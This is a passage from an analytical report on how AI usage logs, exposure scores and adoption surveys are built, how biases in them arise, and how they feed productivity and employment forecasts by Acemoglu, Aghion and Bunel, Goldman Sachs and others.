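A model that rates tasks in 2026 may have been trained on reports of how people use AI, so its exposure scores could partly describe adoption. Henseke and colleagues looked for this by comparing older and newer models from the same company. In one of six comparisons, between two Google models, the newer ratings had shifted towards tasks that people often bring to Claude. They could not tell whether the shift came from reports of that use in the newer model's training data or from a better understanding of the work. Researchers who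 study past employment therefore have good reason to keep the 2023 scores, although forecasters need newer ones.

The ranking has partly predicted where AI use would grow. Among British workers surveyed between late 2023 and mid-2024, reported AI use rose from 31 to 47 percent in the most exposed fifth and did not rise in the least exposed fifth. A government could reasonably use such a ranking to start deciding which occupations to monitor. It would have much less basis for announcing how many jobs are exposed, because that number can change several-fold depending on which model does the rating or how much credit is given for software that does not yet exist.

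## Usage logs from AI companies

The most detailed public usage logs come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets, begun in early 2025, on the use of Anthropic's Claude models. Turning conversations into the Index's figures takes several steps, each of which can introduce errors.

### From a conversation to a statistic

Suppose a restaurant owner asks Claude to write a program that predicts how much fish to order. The conversation can affect the Index only if Anthropic samples it. For the first release, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched one million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to tasks. It excluded business customers, so the owner's request could not have counted if the restaurant had a Team subscription. Later releases also cover Anthropic's application programming interface (API), through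 which other companies' software sends requests to Claude.

The sample dates also matter. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) used data from 5 to 12 February 2026, and a single week can be unusual. Requests about tax were eight times as common just before the American tax deadline in April 2026 as on an average day in May, according to the June release of the Index (Anthropic, 2026). A sample from that week would have made tax preparers look far more exposed to AI than a sample from May. Anthropic now samples conversations every day.

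Anthropic's Clio tool protects users' privacy by having Claude read the conversations and giving researchers only aggregated results. Claude assigns each conversation to one of nearly 20,000 tasks in O\*NET, starting with a broad group of tasks and narrowing it down. An early mistake puts the conversation in the wrong part of the list. Handa and colleagues got similar results when they let one conversation count towards several tasks, but that doesn't show that Claude chose the right tasks.

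Clio then drops every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five users. A zero in the data can therefore mean that nobody used Claude for a task or that too few people did. Like the false zeros in the robot statistics, these zeros fall mostly on small categories.

### The task and the person asking

Adding up tasks by occupation causes the most serious error. Claude would probably match the restaurant owner's request to a programming task, and the Index would then count it under programmers, although no programmer took part. Handa and colleagues similarly warn that questions about nutrition may come from dietitians or from people planning their own meals. Anthropic classifies about 35 percent of conversations in its chat and Cowork products as personal on weekdays, and almost half at weekends.

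The June release gives an idea of how large the error can be. Anthropic linked the Claude use of about 9,700 people to a survey that asked their occupation. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for 4 percent of Claude sessions. If the respondents resemble other Claude users, and managers use Claude as often as everyone else, counting management tasks understates managers' share of use almost sixfold.

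For computer and mathematical occupations, both shares are about 30 percent. This match doesn't prove that programmers held the conversations about programming. Managers and restaurant owners may have held some of them, and programmers may have used Claude to write emails.

In the best-known result of the first release, Handa and colleagues reported that about 36 percent of occupations use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. But they observed only that at least 15 conversations resembled each of those tasks. One of their examples is physical therapists, whose tasks in the Claude data included patient education. Patients asking about their own back pain could produce such conversations even if no therapist used AI.

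OpenAI and Microsoft have published similar studies. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) scores how applicable AI is to each occupation. Yin and Ogut say the scores come from about 200,000 Copilot conversations in September 2024. Microsoft's researchers have since revised the paper, which now cites work from August 2026, but Yin and Ogut's comparison of platforms still uses the 2024 conversations. OpenAI's first study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), is less useful for research on jobs because its public data cover only broad groups of occupations. Its newer study of ChatGPT Enterprise customers, *How Organizations Use AI*, sorts users by job category, which should avoid counting a manager who writes code as a programmer.

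### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined Claude's logs with the 2023 capability ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. They call the result observed exposure. It is meant to show which of the tasks that AI could speed up already involve automated use at work. Mouchel and colleagues set out the calculation for a single task:

**coverage = enough use (1 or 0) × feasible (1 or 0) × automation weight**

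A task has enough use if it appears at least 100 times in work-related Claude traffic, and it is feasible if its capability rating is at least 0.5. The automation weight ranges from 0.5, if people only use Claude to help them, to 1, if they hand over the whole task. An occupation's observed exposure is the average coverage of its tasks, weighted by the time each task takes. The following occupation is invented.

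| Task | Share of time | Capability rating | Work-related uses | Automation weight | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 50% | 1 | 40,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Checking data | 30% | 0.5 | 120 | 1 | 1 |
| Scheduling | 20% | 1 | 95 | 1 | 0 |

Its observed exposure is 60 percent (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1). If people had used Claude for scheduling five more times, it would be 80 percent. Checking data adds as much to the score as writing reports, although people used Claude for reports more than 300 times as often. Observed exposure is therefore neither an adoption rate nor the share of work that AI does. Computer programmers score highest, at 75 percent, but this doesn't mean that Claude does three quarters of their work or that three quarters of them use it.

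The capability filter also sets a task's coverage to zero if raters judged in 2023 that AI could not speed it up, however much people now use Claude for it. Such tasks made up only 3 percent of Claude use in the first four releases, but the share could grow as models improve. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they had to make judgement calls at every step, and report that other choices hardly change the ranking of occupations.

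They found that Claude covered 33 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while AI could in theory speed up 94 percent. Some of this gap reflects work that people do with other companies' models. About 30 percent of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had a score of zero. Mouchel and colleagues found positive coverage for only 7.6 percent of the tasks they could match.

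Massenkoff and McCrory then compared the scores with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points more observed exposure, projected growth over the decade was 0.6 percentage points lower. The capability ratings alone had no such link. This result shows only that government analysts expect slower growth in occupations where people use Claude more, though Massenkoff and McCrory take it as some validation of their measure. They also note that the government's past projections by occupation were little better at predicting employment than extending existing trends would have been.

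They found little effect in actual employment data. Since the release of ChatGPT, unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers had not risen significantly compared with workers with zero exposure, though the test could have missed a difference smaller than about one percentage point. Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant. They found no such decline for older workers. Some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs or returned to education, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately.

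### How a platform's users distort the scores

Yin and Ogut examined what happens when economists treat such scores as fixed features of occupations. They compared each occupational group's share of employment with its share of Claude conversations in February 2026. Their "enterprise" data come from the API.

| Occupational group | US employment | Consumer conversations | Enterprise conversations |
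|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

They call the ratio of an occupation's share of conversations to its share of employment ψ. For computer and mathematical occupations, ψ is 9.5 in the consumer data (32.3 / 3.4) and 15.2 in the enterprise data. For food preparation in the consumer data it is 0.08. They then write the score that a researcher gets from the logs as:

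**measured exposure = ψ × true exposure + η + u**

Here u is random noise, and η is the error that arises when workers in an occupation use AI for an unrepresentative selection of their tasks. For example, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7 percent of researchers' Claude sessions but an estimated 27.6 percent of their working time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, data analysis made up 48.1 percent of sessions.

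In their error formula, the estimated coefficient is the true one times λκ / (λ²κ + 1). Here λ is the factor by which the mix of users stretches or compresses the exposure scale, and κ is the ratio of the variance of true exposure to the variance of the remaining error. A regression divides the covariance of the outcome and the score by the variance of the score. Rescaling exposure multiplies the covariance by λ but multiplies the part of the variance that comes from true exposure by λ², so an estimate from raw scores can be too small or too large.

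In their own regressions, however, Yin and Ogut first convert every score into standard deviations, which removes any stretching of the scale. Under the formula's assumptions, the estimate then equals the true effect of one standard deviation of exposure multiplied by the correlation between measured and true exposure. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the estimate can be too small but not too large. If one score had a correlation of 0.90 with true exposure and another had 0.47, the first would produce an estimate 1.9 times as large as the second.

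They used 13.1 million yearly worker records for 2015 to 2024 from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. They compared employment in more and less exposed occupations before and after 2022, changing only the exposure score between regressions. When the score was based on Claude's consumer conversations from December 2024, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.116 percentage points, or about one person in 860. The fall was 0.222 points with consumer conversations from February 2026, 0.191 with Microsoft's scores, and 0.139 with the published observed exposure scores.

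### The change of sign

Yin and Ogut report that the coefficients from ten scores are all negative, and also that the consumer and enterprise channels produce opposite signs. These two findings come from different sets of regressions. In the table, "conversation shares" are scores based only on each occupation's share of Claude use, while "observed exposure" applies Massenkoff and McCrory's method to the conversations from one channel.

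| Change in employment (points) | August 2025 data | February 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation shares, consumer | −0.163 | −0.222 |
| Conversation shares, enterprise | −0.144 | −0.152 |
| Observed exposure, consumer | −0.087 | −0.076 |
| Observed exposure, enterprise | +0.015 | +0.055 |

The sign changes only under the observed exposure recipe, which Yin and Ogut tested on about half as many records. None of the positive enterprise estimates is statistically significant, including the one for November 2025. Of the three consumer estimates, only the one for November is significant at the 5 percent level. The reversal is therefore much less certain than the abstract suggests.

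The 1.9-fold range also leaves out two of the ten results, which come from scores that Yin and Ogut adjusted to match the workforce. One of these scores gives a coefficient of −0.010, and including it makes the largest estimate 22 times the smallest.

They attribute the reversal to differences between the two channels' users, because both channels run on the same models and Anthropic classifies their conversations in the same way. But many API requests come from software that runs without a worker typing anything, so the two channels also record different kinds of use.

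Changes from one release to the next are just as hard to interpret. Between the December 2024 and February 2026 data, the estimated fall in employment nearly doubled using consumer conversation shares but shrank from 0.113 to 0.083 points using the observed exposure recipe. The logs also changed quickly, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24 to 19 percent of use on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, according to The Decoder. Yin and Ogut found that 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking between December 2024 and February 2026, even though the two rankings had a correlation of 0.85.

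None of these coefficients is a reliable estimate of AI's effect on employment. For six of the ten scores, employment in exposed occupations was already on a different trend before 2022. The comparison still shows that a researcher's choice of platform, channel and release can change the result.

### Reweighting to the workforce

Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's score by ψ to correct for the mix of users. This shrinks the employment coefficient for observed exposure by 93 percent, from −0.139 to −0.010. The coefficient for Microsoft's scores, whose occupational mix is closest to the workforce's, shrinks by 42 percent, from −0.191 to −0.110. The link between observed exposure and projected job growth shrinks by 45 percent, from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points per standard deviation.

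The correction can remove too much, because ψ also reflects real differences in adoption. Suppose an economy has 100 programmers and 100 cooks, and everyone who uses AI uses the same product equally often. If 50 programmers and five cooks use it, programmers will account for 91 percent of conversations, and ψ will be 1.8 for programmers and 0.2 for cooks. The log covers every user, so there is no platform selection, but dividing by ψ would still erase the tenfold difference in adoption. Erasing it makes sense when measuring what AI could do in each occupation, which is how Yin and Ogut define true exposure, but a forecaster who wants to know where people use AI needs that difference.

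Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range that contains the true effect. For employment, the range is a fall of 0.01 to 0.14 percentage points, and for projected growth it is 0.38 to 0.70 points. This assumes that people's selection of tasks within an occupation biases the estimate in the same direction as the mix of occupations does, without reversing the order of the two estimates. Yin and Ogut say current data cannot test this assumption.

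This assumption does not lead to their range if the two biases simply add up. Suppose the true effect on projected growth is −0.30 points, the mix of occupations adds −0.32 and the selection of tasks adds −0.08. The original estimate is then −0.70 and the reweighted one −0.38, as in the paper, but the true effect lies outside the range. For it to lie inside, the error left after reweighting would have to push the estimate towards zero. Random noise could do that, but Yin and Ogut do not show that it does. Their range is better read as a measure of how much the estimate depends on the occupational mix. One of their tables gives another range, 0.38 to 1.74, but it combines estimates of opposite sign, and they advise against it in the text.

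Those opposite signs appear when they replace observed exposure with other measures of AI use. When exposure is one standard deviation higher, projected growth is 1.50 percentage points lower using Microsoft's scores but 1.74 points higher using ChatGPT data. The ChatGPT data are crude because they give many occupations the same value. But the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers directly, also gives a positive figure, 1.67 points, although for only 270 occupations. The negative link that Massenkoff and McCrory found therefore does not hold for AI use in general.

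### Instructions for AI agents as a record of delegation

A conversation doesn't show whether somebody relies on AI for a task or was only trying it out. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for stronger evidence in skill files, written instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a particular job. Writing one takes some effort, so they treat it as a sign that somebody has decided to delegate the work.

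They started with 3.8 million skill files published on GitHub, a code-sharing website, by July 2026. After removing duplicates and files that were unusable, not in English or unrelated to work, they had 887,568. They measured how similar each file's description was to each of about 18,000 O\*NET tasks, averaged each task's similarity over all files, and combined these averages into a score for each occupation.

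Computer programmers have the highest score (0.191), and management analysts come third. Oral surgeons have the lowest (0.041). The ranking correlates more strongly with the capability ratings (0.47) than with observed exposure (0.26). Scores rise with pay in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less and fall with pay in those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly educated professionals may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may choose to automate their work more slowly. They found the same patterns in a separate collection of skill files from a marketplace run by the AI company Manus.

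The files are weaker evidence of delegation than the study's title suggests. They don't show whether anyone ran the instructions or what the people who wrote them do for a living. Most contributors are technically skilled early adopters, and companies keep many of their instructions private.

Averaging over all files can also give a task that nobody has written instructions for a higher score than one that some files closely match. Suppose 1 percent of the files have a similarity of 0.9 to a task and the rest have a similarity of 0.05. The task scores about 0.06. Another task that vaguely resembles every file, with a similarity of 0.15, scores more than twice as much. The index may therefore partly measure how much an occupation's task descriptions sound like writing about software.

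### Missing countries, missing models and interested publishers

Anthropic (2025) added a breakdown by country to the Index in September 2025, but a country's Claude use depends on Claude's market share there as well as on how many people use AI. Where Claude use is low, workers may be using ChatGPT instead. If 40 percent of workers use AI in each of two countries, and a quarter of those users choose Claude in one but only a twentieth in the other, Claude use per worker will be five times as high in the first.

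The largest gap is in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude and most users rely on domestic models whose developers publish nothing comparable to the Index. No company's logs include models that people run on their own computers, because those conversations never reach an AI company. Businesses with confidential data have a particular reason to run models this way, so the logs probably understate AI use in fields such as medicine and law. The Index also leaves out companies that buy access to Claude through a cloud provider, because its API data covers only traffic sent directly to Anthropic.

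Companies that publish these data also have a stake in the results. Evidence of wide use helps an AI company attract customers and investors, and evidence that AI assists workers without replacing them may help it with regulators. According to Anthropic's *Economics* page, the company publishes the Index and funds outside research on AI's economic effects. It decides what to measure and when to change the categories, and it uses its own model to classify the conversations. Outsiders cannot read the conversations to check the results.

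There is no sign that Anthropic has falsified anything, and some of its findings are unflattering, such as the finding that Claude covers little of the work that AI could do. Anthropic also releases figures for individual tasks, which Yin and Ogut used to criticise the scores. An independent auditor could check the classification against a sample of conversations without making the conversations public.

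### What logs measure well

The logs give more detail about tasks than any survey does. Anthropic sorts what Claude produces into more than 30 types, from translations to database queries, and can separate work from personal use for each. For instance, about 80 percent of conversations that produce marketing content are for work, compared with 13 percent of those that produce creative writing.

Logs also let Anthropic track use by the hour, whereas a survey takes weeks to reveal a change in behaviour. If a new product led people to give AI a kind of work they used to do themselves, the change would probably appear in the logs long before it appeared in employment statistics.

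Logs may be most useful for measuring how intensively people use AI. In Anthropic's data, a conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median, so building an app uses at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation. Logs also show how much people delegate. When people write a blog post with Claude's chat and Cowork products, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with a single request in the median Claude Code session for the same task.

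Usage logs leave out people who don't use AI, so a researcher would still need a survey to find out what share of accountants, for example, use it at all. The logs could then show how much those accountants use AI, provided the company knows which of its users are accountants.

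## How adoption figures change a forecast

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. The MIT economist, who also co-wrote *Robots and Jobs*, first released the calculation in April 2024. It rests on Hulten's theorem, by which a cost saving in one activity raises productivity in the whole economy by the saving times that activity's share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out the calculation as four numbers multiplied together:

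**productivity gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs**

With Acemoglu's inputs this is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or 0.7 percent over the whole ten years. The last two numbers multiply to an average cost saving of about 15 percent. Acemoglu later lowered that saving to about 14 percent, which reduces the total to 0.66 percent. He also expected AI to save less on tasks that are hard to learn. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), that adjustment brought the April estimate down from 0.71 to 0.55 percent.

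### Where the 23 percent came from

The adoption input is the profitable share, which is neither a survey result nor a forecast. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated it in *Beyond AI Exposure*, a study of computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. For each of 414 visual tasks, they compared the wages a firm would save with the cost of a system that did the task as well as a person. In their example, a bakery's five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. At the costs of the time, the tasks that were profitable to automate accounted for 23 percent of the pay that went to visual tasks.

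Acemoglu used this figure as the share of all exposed work that firms would profitably automate within ten years, which goes well beyond what it measured. Much of the exposed work in his calculation involves language, and costs change over a decade. The bakery would have to build its own vision system, but it can rent a chatbot for $20 a month. The figure also fits badly with his next input, the 27 percent saving. Svanberg and colleagues asked when it pays to replace a person on a task completely, but the saving is an average from two studies in which AI helped people to write and to answer customers. A system that only helps someone can usually be less accurate and cheaper, so it should be profitable for more tasks.

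*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, shows how much renting matters. It allows for systems that do part of a visual task and leave the rest to a person. Automation is worthwhile for work that accounts for 10.8 percent of the pay for visual tasks if every firm needs its own system, and 96.7 percent if all firms in an industry group can share one. The two studies use different models, so the drop from 23 to 10.8 percent doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive. With separate systems, fewer than one firm in 10,000 automates anything, because only the largest have enough visual work to cover the cost. A firm-weighted adoption rate would then be close to zero even though machines were doing about a tenth of the visual work.

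### The same formula with other adoption shares

The table keeps Acemoglu's other inputs and changes only the adoption share.

| Adoption share | What it measures | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | Pay for visual tasks worth automating | 0.7% |
| 25% | Firms using AI, BTOS, November 2026 | 0.8% |
| 45% | Workers using generative AI, May 2026 | 1.4% |
| 50% | Exposed work, Aghion and Bunel's baseline | 1.5% |
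| 78% | Employees at firms using AI, November 2025 | 2.4% |
| 80% | Exposed work, Aghion and Bunel's upper limit | 2.5% |
| 100% | All exposed work | 3.1% |

The three survey rates do not belong in the formula, because they count firms or people instead of work and describe the present instead of the next decade. A forecaster who used them could triple the estimate by switching from one survey to another. But even full adoption yields only 3.1 percent, so getting much larger gains from this formula requires changing the other inputs too.

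By one measure, AI use has already passed the level that Acemoglu expected after ten years. His first two inputs imply that AI would affect 4.6 percent of the economy's work. In the Real-Time Population Survey, AI assisted 6.3 percent of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, and workers thought it saved them 2.2 percent of their hours. If they are right and the saved time goes into other work, multiplying that saving by labour's share of costs gives a productivity gain of about 1.3 percent, nearly twice Acemoglu's ten-year estimate.

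The 2024 estimate is best read as a judgement about AI as it was then. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites an October 2026 interview in which Acemoglu said AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but adoption in production was still slow.

### Aghion and Bunel's reply

Aghion and Bunel put larger numbers into the same formula and got a gain almost ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
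|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

Aghion and Bunel object that the 23 percent assumes that the cost of AI will not fall for a decade. Svanberg and colleagues also modelled falling costs. From these scenarios, Aghion and Bunel estimate that the profitable share would reach about 50 percent after ten years if costs fell by 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they halved every year. The 22 percent estimate covers only computing costs. A vision system also needs engineers and labelled images, which may not become cheaper as quickly, so 50 percent could be too high for vision. It could easily be too low for language models that thousands of firms rent from the same provider.

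The largest difference between the two estimates is in exposure. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study that scored jobs by the abilities they require instead of by their tasks. That study does not give a share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that it would be similar to the 60 percent. For the cost saving, they include an experiment with programmers that Acemoglu left out because it tested a very narrow task.

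Their baseline is 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. They call this a median, but it comes from one combination of inputs they chose, and the full set of combinations gives results from 0.07 to 1.24 points. As a check that requires no adoption figure, they looked at how much productivity growth rose during earlier technological waves. It rose by 1.3 points a year with electricity in Europe and 0.8 points with computers in the United States.

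### Estimates since 2024

Most later estimates that use related methods are higher than Acemoglu's. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, economists at the OECD, followed his first step, then added differences between industries, and estimated 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Anthropic combined the same accounting with records of Claude use and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points, according to adhikars11 (2026) in *AI Economics*. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also builds on Acemoglu's framework, but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

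*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives the highest forecast, a productivity gain of 20 percent over ten years. It keeps Acemoglu's exposed share and labour share, but raises the effect per task to 175 percent based on new experiments and omits his 23 percent adoption share. This omission amounts to assuming that firms will use AI for every exposed task.

The calculation also treats a 175 percent productivity boost as a cost saving, though no saving can exceed 100 percent. Taken literally, the boost means that a worker produces 2.75 times as much per hour and needs 36 percent of the time for each task, which saves 64 percent of the labour. With 64 percent in the formula, the gain is about 7 percent if the economy's mix of tasks stays the same. Restoring the 23 percent as well reduces the gain to 1.7 percent.

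### Why a productivity gain is not a jobs forecast

Removing labour's share of costs from the formula gives the forecast chain. Acemoglu's inputs then imply that the economy could produce the same output with 1.2 percent less labour, which is the work of about 2 million people in a workforce of 160 million. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply 12 percent less labour, or the work of about 19 million people.

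Neither paper turns these figures into job losses. The formula gives the same gain whether firms dismiss the workers they no longer need or keep them and sell more, as a translation agency might when its orders grow. It also leaves out new kinds of work.

The economists' jobs forecasts are only loosely connected to their productivity estimates. On a Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026, Acemoglu predicted a net loss of jobs within five years, which he put at "less than two to four percent". On the same podcast, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise productivity by 15 percent with no permanent loss of jobs. Acemoglu's productivity estimate from 2024 is about a twentieth of Briggs's, yet he expects the larger net loss. He thinks companies are investing in AI that replaces workers and investing too little in AI that makes them more useful.

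### How the starting level changes the timing

Adoption figures also determine when a forecaster expects the effects to arrive. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. On the simplest version of that curve, the log-odds of adoption rise by the same amount every year:

**log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))**

Here p is the adoption rate. In the last year of the old BTOS question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 5.7 to 9.6 percent, an increase of 0.56 in the log-odds. The table applies the same log-odds increase to different starting levels.

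| Starting rate | What it measures | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Firms, old BTOS question | 3.9 years |
| 18% | Firms, new BTOS question | 2.7 years |
| 41% | Workers using generative AI | 8 months |
| 78% | Employees at firms using AI | Already past it |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. All the starting rates come from late 2025, so the timings differ only because the surveys count different things. The example takes its growth rate from one survey and assumes that every firm or worker eventually adopts AI. If adoption among firms levelled off at 60 percent instead, the same data would imply that it takes 4.1 years, not 2.7, to rise from 18 percent to the halfway mark.

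So far the curve has predicted adoption reasonably well for firms and less well for workers. Starting from 18 percent at the end of 2025, it gives 26 percent for firms at the beginning of November 2026, when the BTOS rate was 25.0 percent. For workers it gives 48 percent in May 2026, but the survey found 45 percent. The worker forecast used the growth rate for firms, which was too fast for workers, many of whom had started using AI earlier.

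The same exercise goes wrong if an analyst overlooks the change in the BTOS question and treats the jump it caused as growth. The rise from 5.7 percent in September 2024 to 18 percent in December 2025 then implies that the log-odds of adoption increase by 1.03 a year, almost double the true pace. At that rate, adoption would reach 50 percent in a year and a half instead of 2.7 years, and the forecast for the beginning of November 2026 would be 34 percent, which is 9 points too high after ten months.

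Firms' own plans offer a separate check on the near future. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 28.2 percent of firms in the latest BTOS results expected to use AI within six months. Recent adoption was 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted half a year earlier. If they underestimate it by the same amount again, adoption will reach 30.5 percent in the spring of 2027, close to the curve's 30.6 percent. Two methods that agree over six months can still diverge widely over ten years, and the plans don't show how much work firms will give to AI.

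### What the current job forecasts assume

Goldman Sachs has published the most detailed series of forecasts, and none of them starts from a measured adoption rate. *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers if firms adopted it widely, with a range from 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. The bank's economists cited a survey in which 9.3 percent of companies used AI in production, but only as evidence that most of the effect was still to come. Their forecast assumed full adoption, which would raise productivity by 15 percent. They then converted this productivity gain into displaced workers using the record of earlier technologies.

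In March, Goldman's *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) still forecast that 6 to 7 percent of workers would be displaced. By June, Briggs was forecasting 9 percent, or 15 million workers, over ten years. Both forecasts assumed a 15 percent productivity gain, so the assumed displacement for each percent of productivity must have risen from about 0.43 percent of workers to 0.6 percent. In October, Briggs added that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

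Goldman's unemployment forecast depends on how quickly AI is adopted. Its August 2025 report estimates that each percentage point of productivity growth from technology temporarily raises the unemployment rate by 0.3 points. A 15 percent gain spread over ten years is about 1.5 points a year, which would add 0.45 points to unemployment, close to the half point in the report. If the same gain arrived in five years, unemployment would rise by 0.9 points. *Don’t expect an AI job apocalypse*, by fasterplease, describes an alternative Goldman scenario in which unemployment rises by roughly 1.2 points if adoption is faster or AI displaces more labour than past technologies did.

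| Forecast | Adoption input and its source | Effect per unit adopted | Result | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, June 2026 | Full adoption in about ten years, assumed | 0.6% of workers per 1% of productivity, from past technologies | 9% displaced, later re-employed | 3 to 14% in the 2025 version |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2025 | Current uses spread to the whole economy, assumed | Jobs fall in proportion to efficiency gains | 2.5% of jobs at risk | No range given |
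| Acemoglu, June 2026 | Slow adoption, his judgement of the available software | His judgement | Net loss below 2 to 4% in five years | Much more uncertain after that |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | Each executive's plans for the firm | Each executive's expectation | Net loss of 0.7% in three years | Employees expect a gain of 0.5% |

The results are not directly comparable. Goldman's 9 percent includes everyone who has to change jobs, even those who quickly find another one, while Acemoglu and the executives predict the change in total employment. Total employment could fall by 3 percent whether 4 percent or 15 percent of workers were displaced.

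Acemoglu is cautious about adoption because large employers lack reliable, easy-to-use applications that they could install without building their own. He sees customer service and back-office workers as the most vulnerable, and counts 8 or 9 million of them. The upper end of his forecast, a net loss of 4 percent, would be about 6.4 million jobs, equivalent to three quarters of that group. Reaching it within five years would require most of those jobs to disappear, or AI to eliminate many jobs elsewhere.

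### Which input matters most

In productivity forecasts, uncertainty about adoption matters nearly as much as uncertainty about exposure. In Aghion and Bunel's ranges, the highest exposed share is 3.7 times the lowest, the highest profitable share (the adoption term) 3.5 times and the highest cost saving 1.5 times. Combined, these give a 19-fold range of forecasts. If economists knew that firms would use AI for exactly half of the exposed work in ten years, the range would shrink to about fivefold, from 0.14 to 0.78 points a year. A perfect survey of adoption today would narrow it much less, because the formula uses the adoption share a decade from now.

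Better adoption data would often help less with forecasts of jobs, because adoption can raise employment in one occupation and lower it in another. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who worked on both studies of computer vision, gave two examples on the Goldman podcast. Satellite navigation took over the most skilled part of a taxi driver's job, which was knowing the streets. Many more people could then do the work, so pay fell and the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers took over the least skilled part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders with higher pay. Both technologies spread through the whole occupation, so nobody could have predicted from adoption rates which occupation would grow. Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, likewise finds employment rising in roles where AI mainly assists people, though she estimates a modest loss overall.

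Job creation can outweigh any plausible error in adoption. According to Briggs, the American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. He argues that creating jobs 5 percent faster would be enough to absorb everyone AI displaces, since it would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or the 15 million over ten years that he forecasts AI will displace. If the increase were only 2.5 percent, 7.5 million people would be left without a job, while at 7.5 percent employment would end up 7.5 million higher. Economists would have to predict the pace of job creation to within a couple of percent just to know whether employment will rise or fall. Acemoglu notes that since the late 1970s the creation of new work has mostly fallen short of the losses.

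Better technology can also change the forecast while the adoption rate stays the same. A firm that used a chatbot in 2024 and runs a team of AI agents in 2026 counts as one adopter in both years. Goldman's estimate that 2.5 percent of jobs are at risk assumes that current uses of AI spread everywhere, while the 6 to 7 percent estimate in the same report is based on what AI will eventually do. Both assume wide adoption, so most of the gap between them must come from new uses and from the way Goldman converts productivity into jobs. Jones and Tonetti make a related point about automation in general. A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines improve faster than people do.

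The business cycle may matter more than adoption figures over the next few years. Briggs found that firms have automated routine jobs mostly during recessions. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point rise in the national unemployment rate. If that pattern held, a recession that raised unemployment by 3 points would cut employment in such occupations by an extra 12 percent over five years, even if no more firms adopted AI.

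## What employment data show under different AI measures

Payroll records and household surveys show people's jobs and ages, but rarely whether they use AI. Economists looking for early effects on employment therefore have to get their measure of AI from another source, and their choice of measure affects what they find. The best-known American study sorts occupations by exposure score and finds a large shortfall in jobs for young workers. A Danish study uses workers' own reports of whether they use AI and finds almost no effect on the pay or hours of those who do.

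### Young workers in American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. The sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by the β exposure score that GPT-4 produced in 2023, and tracks employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

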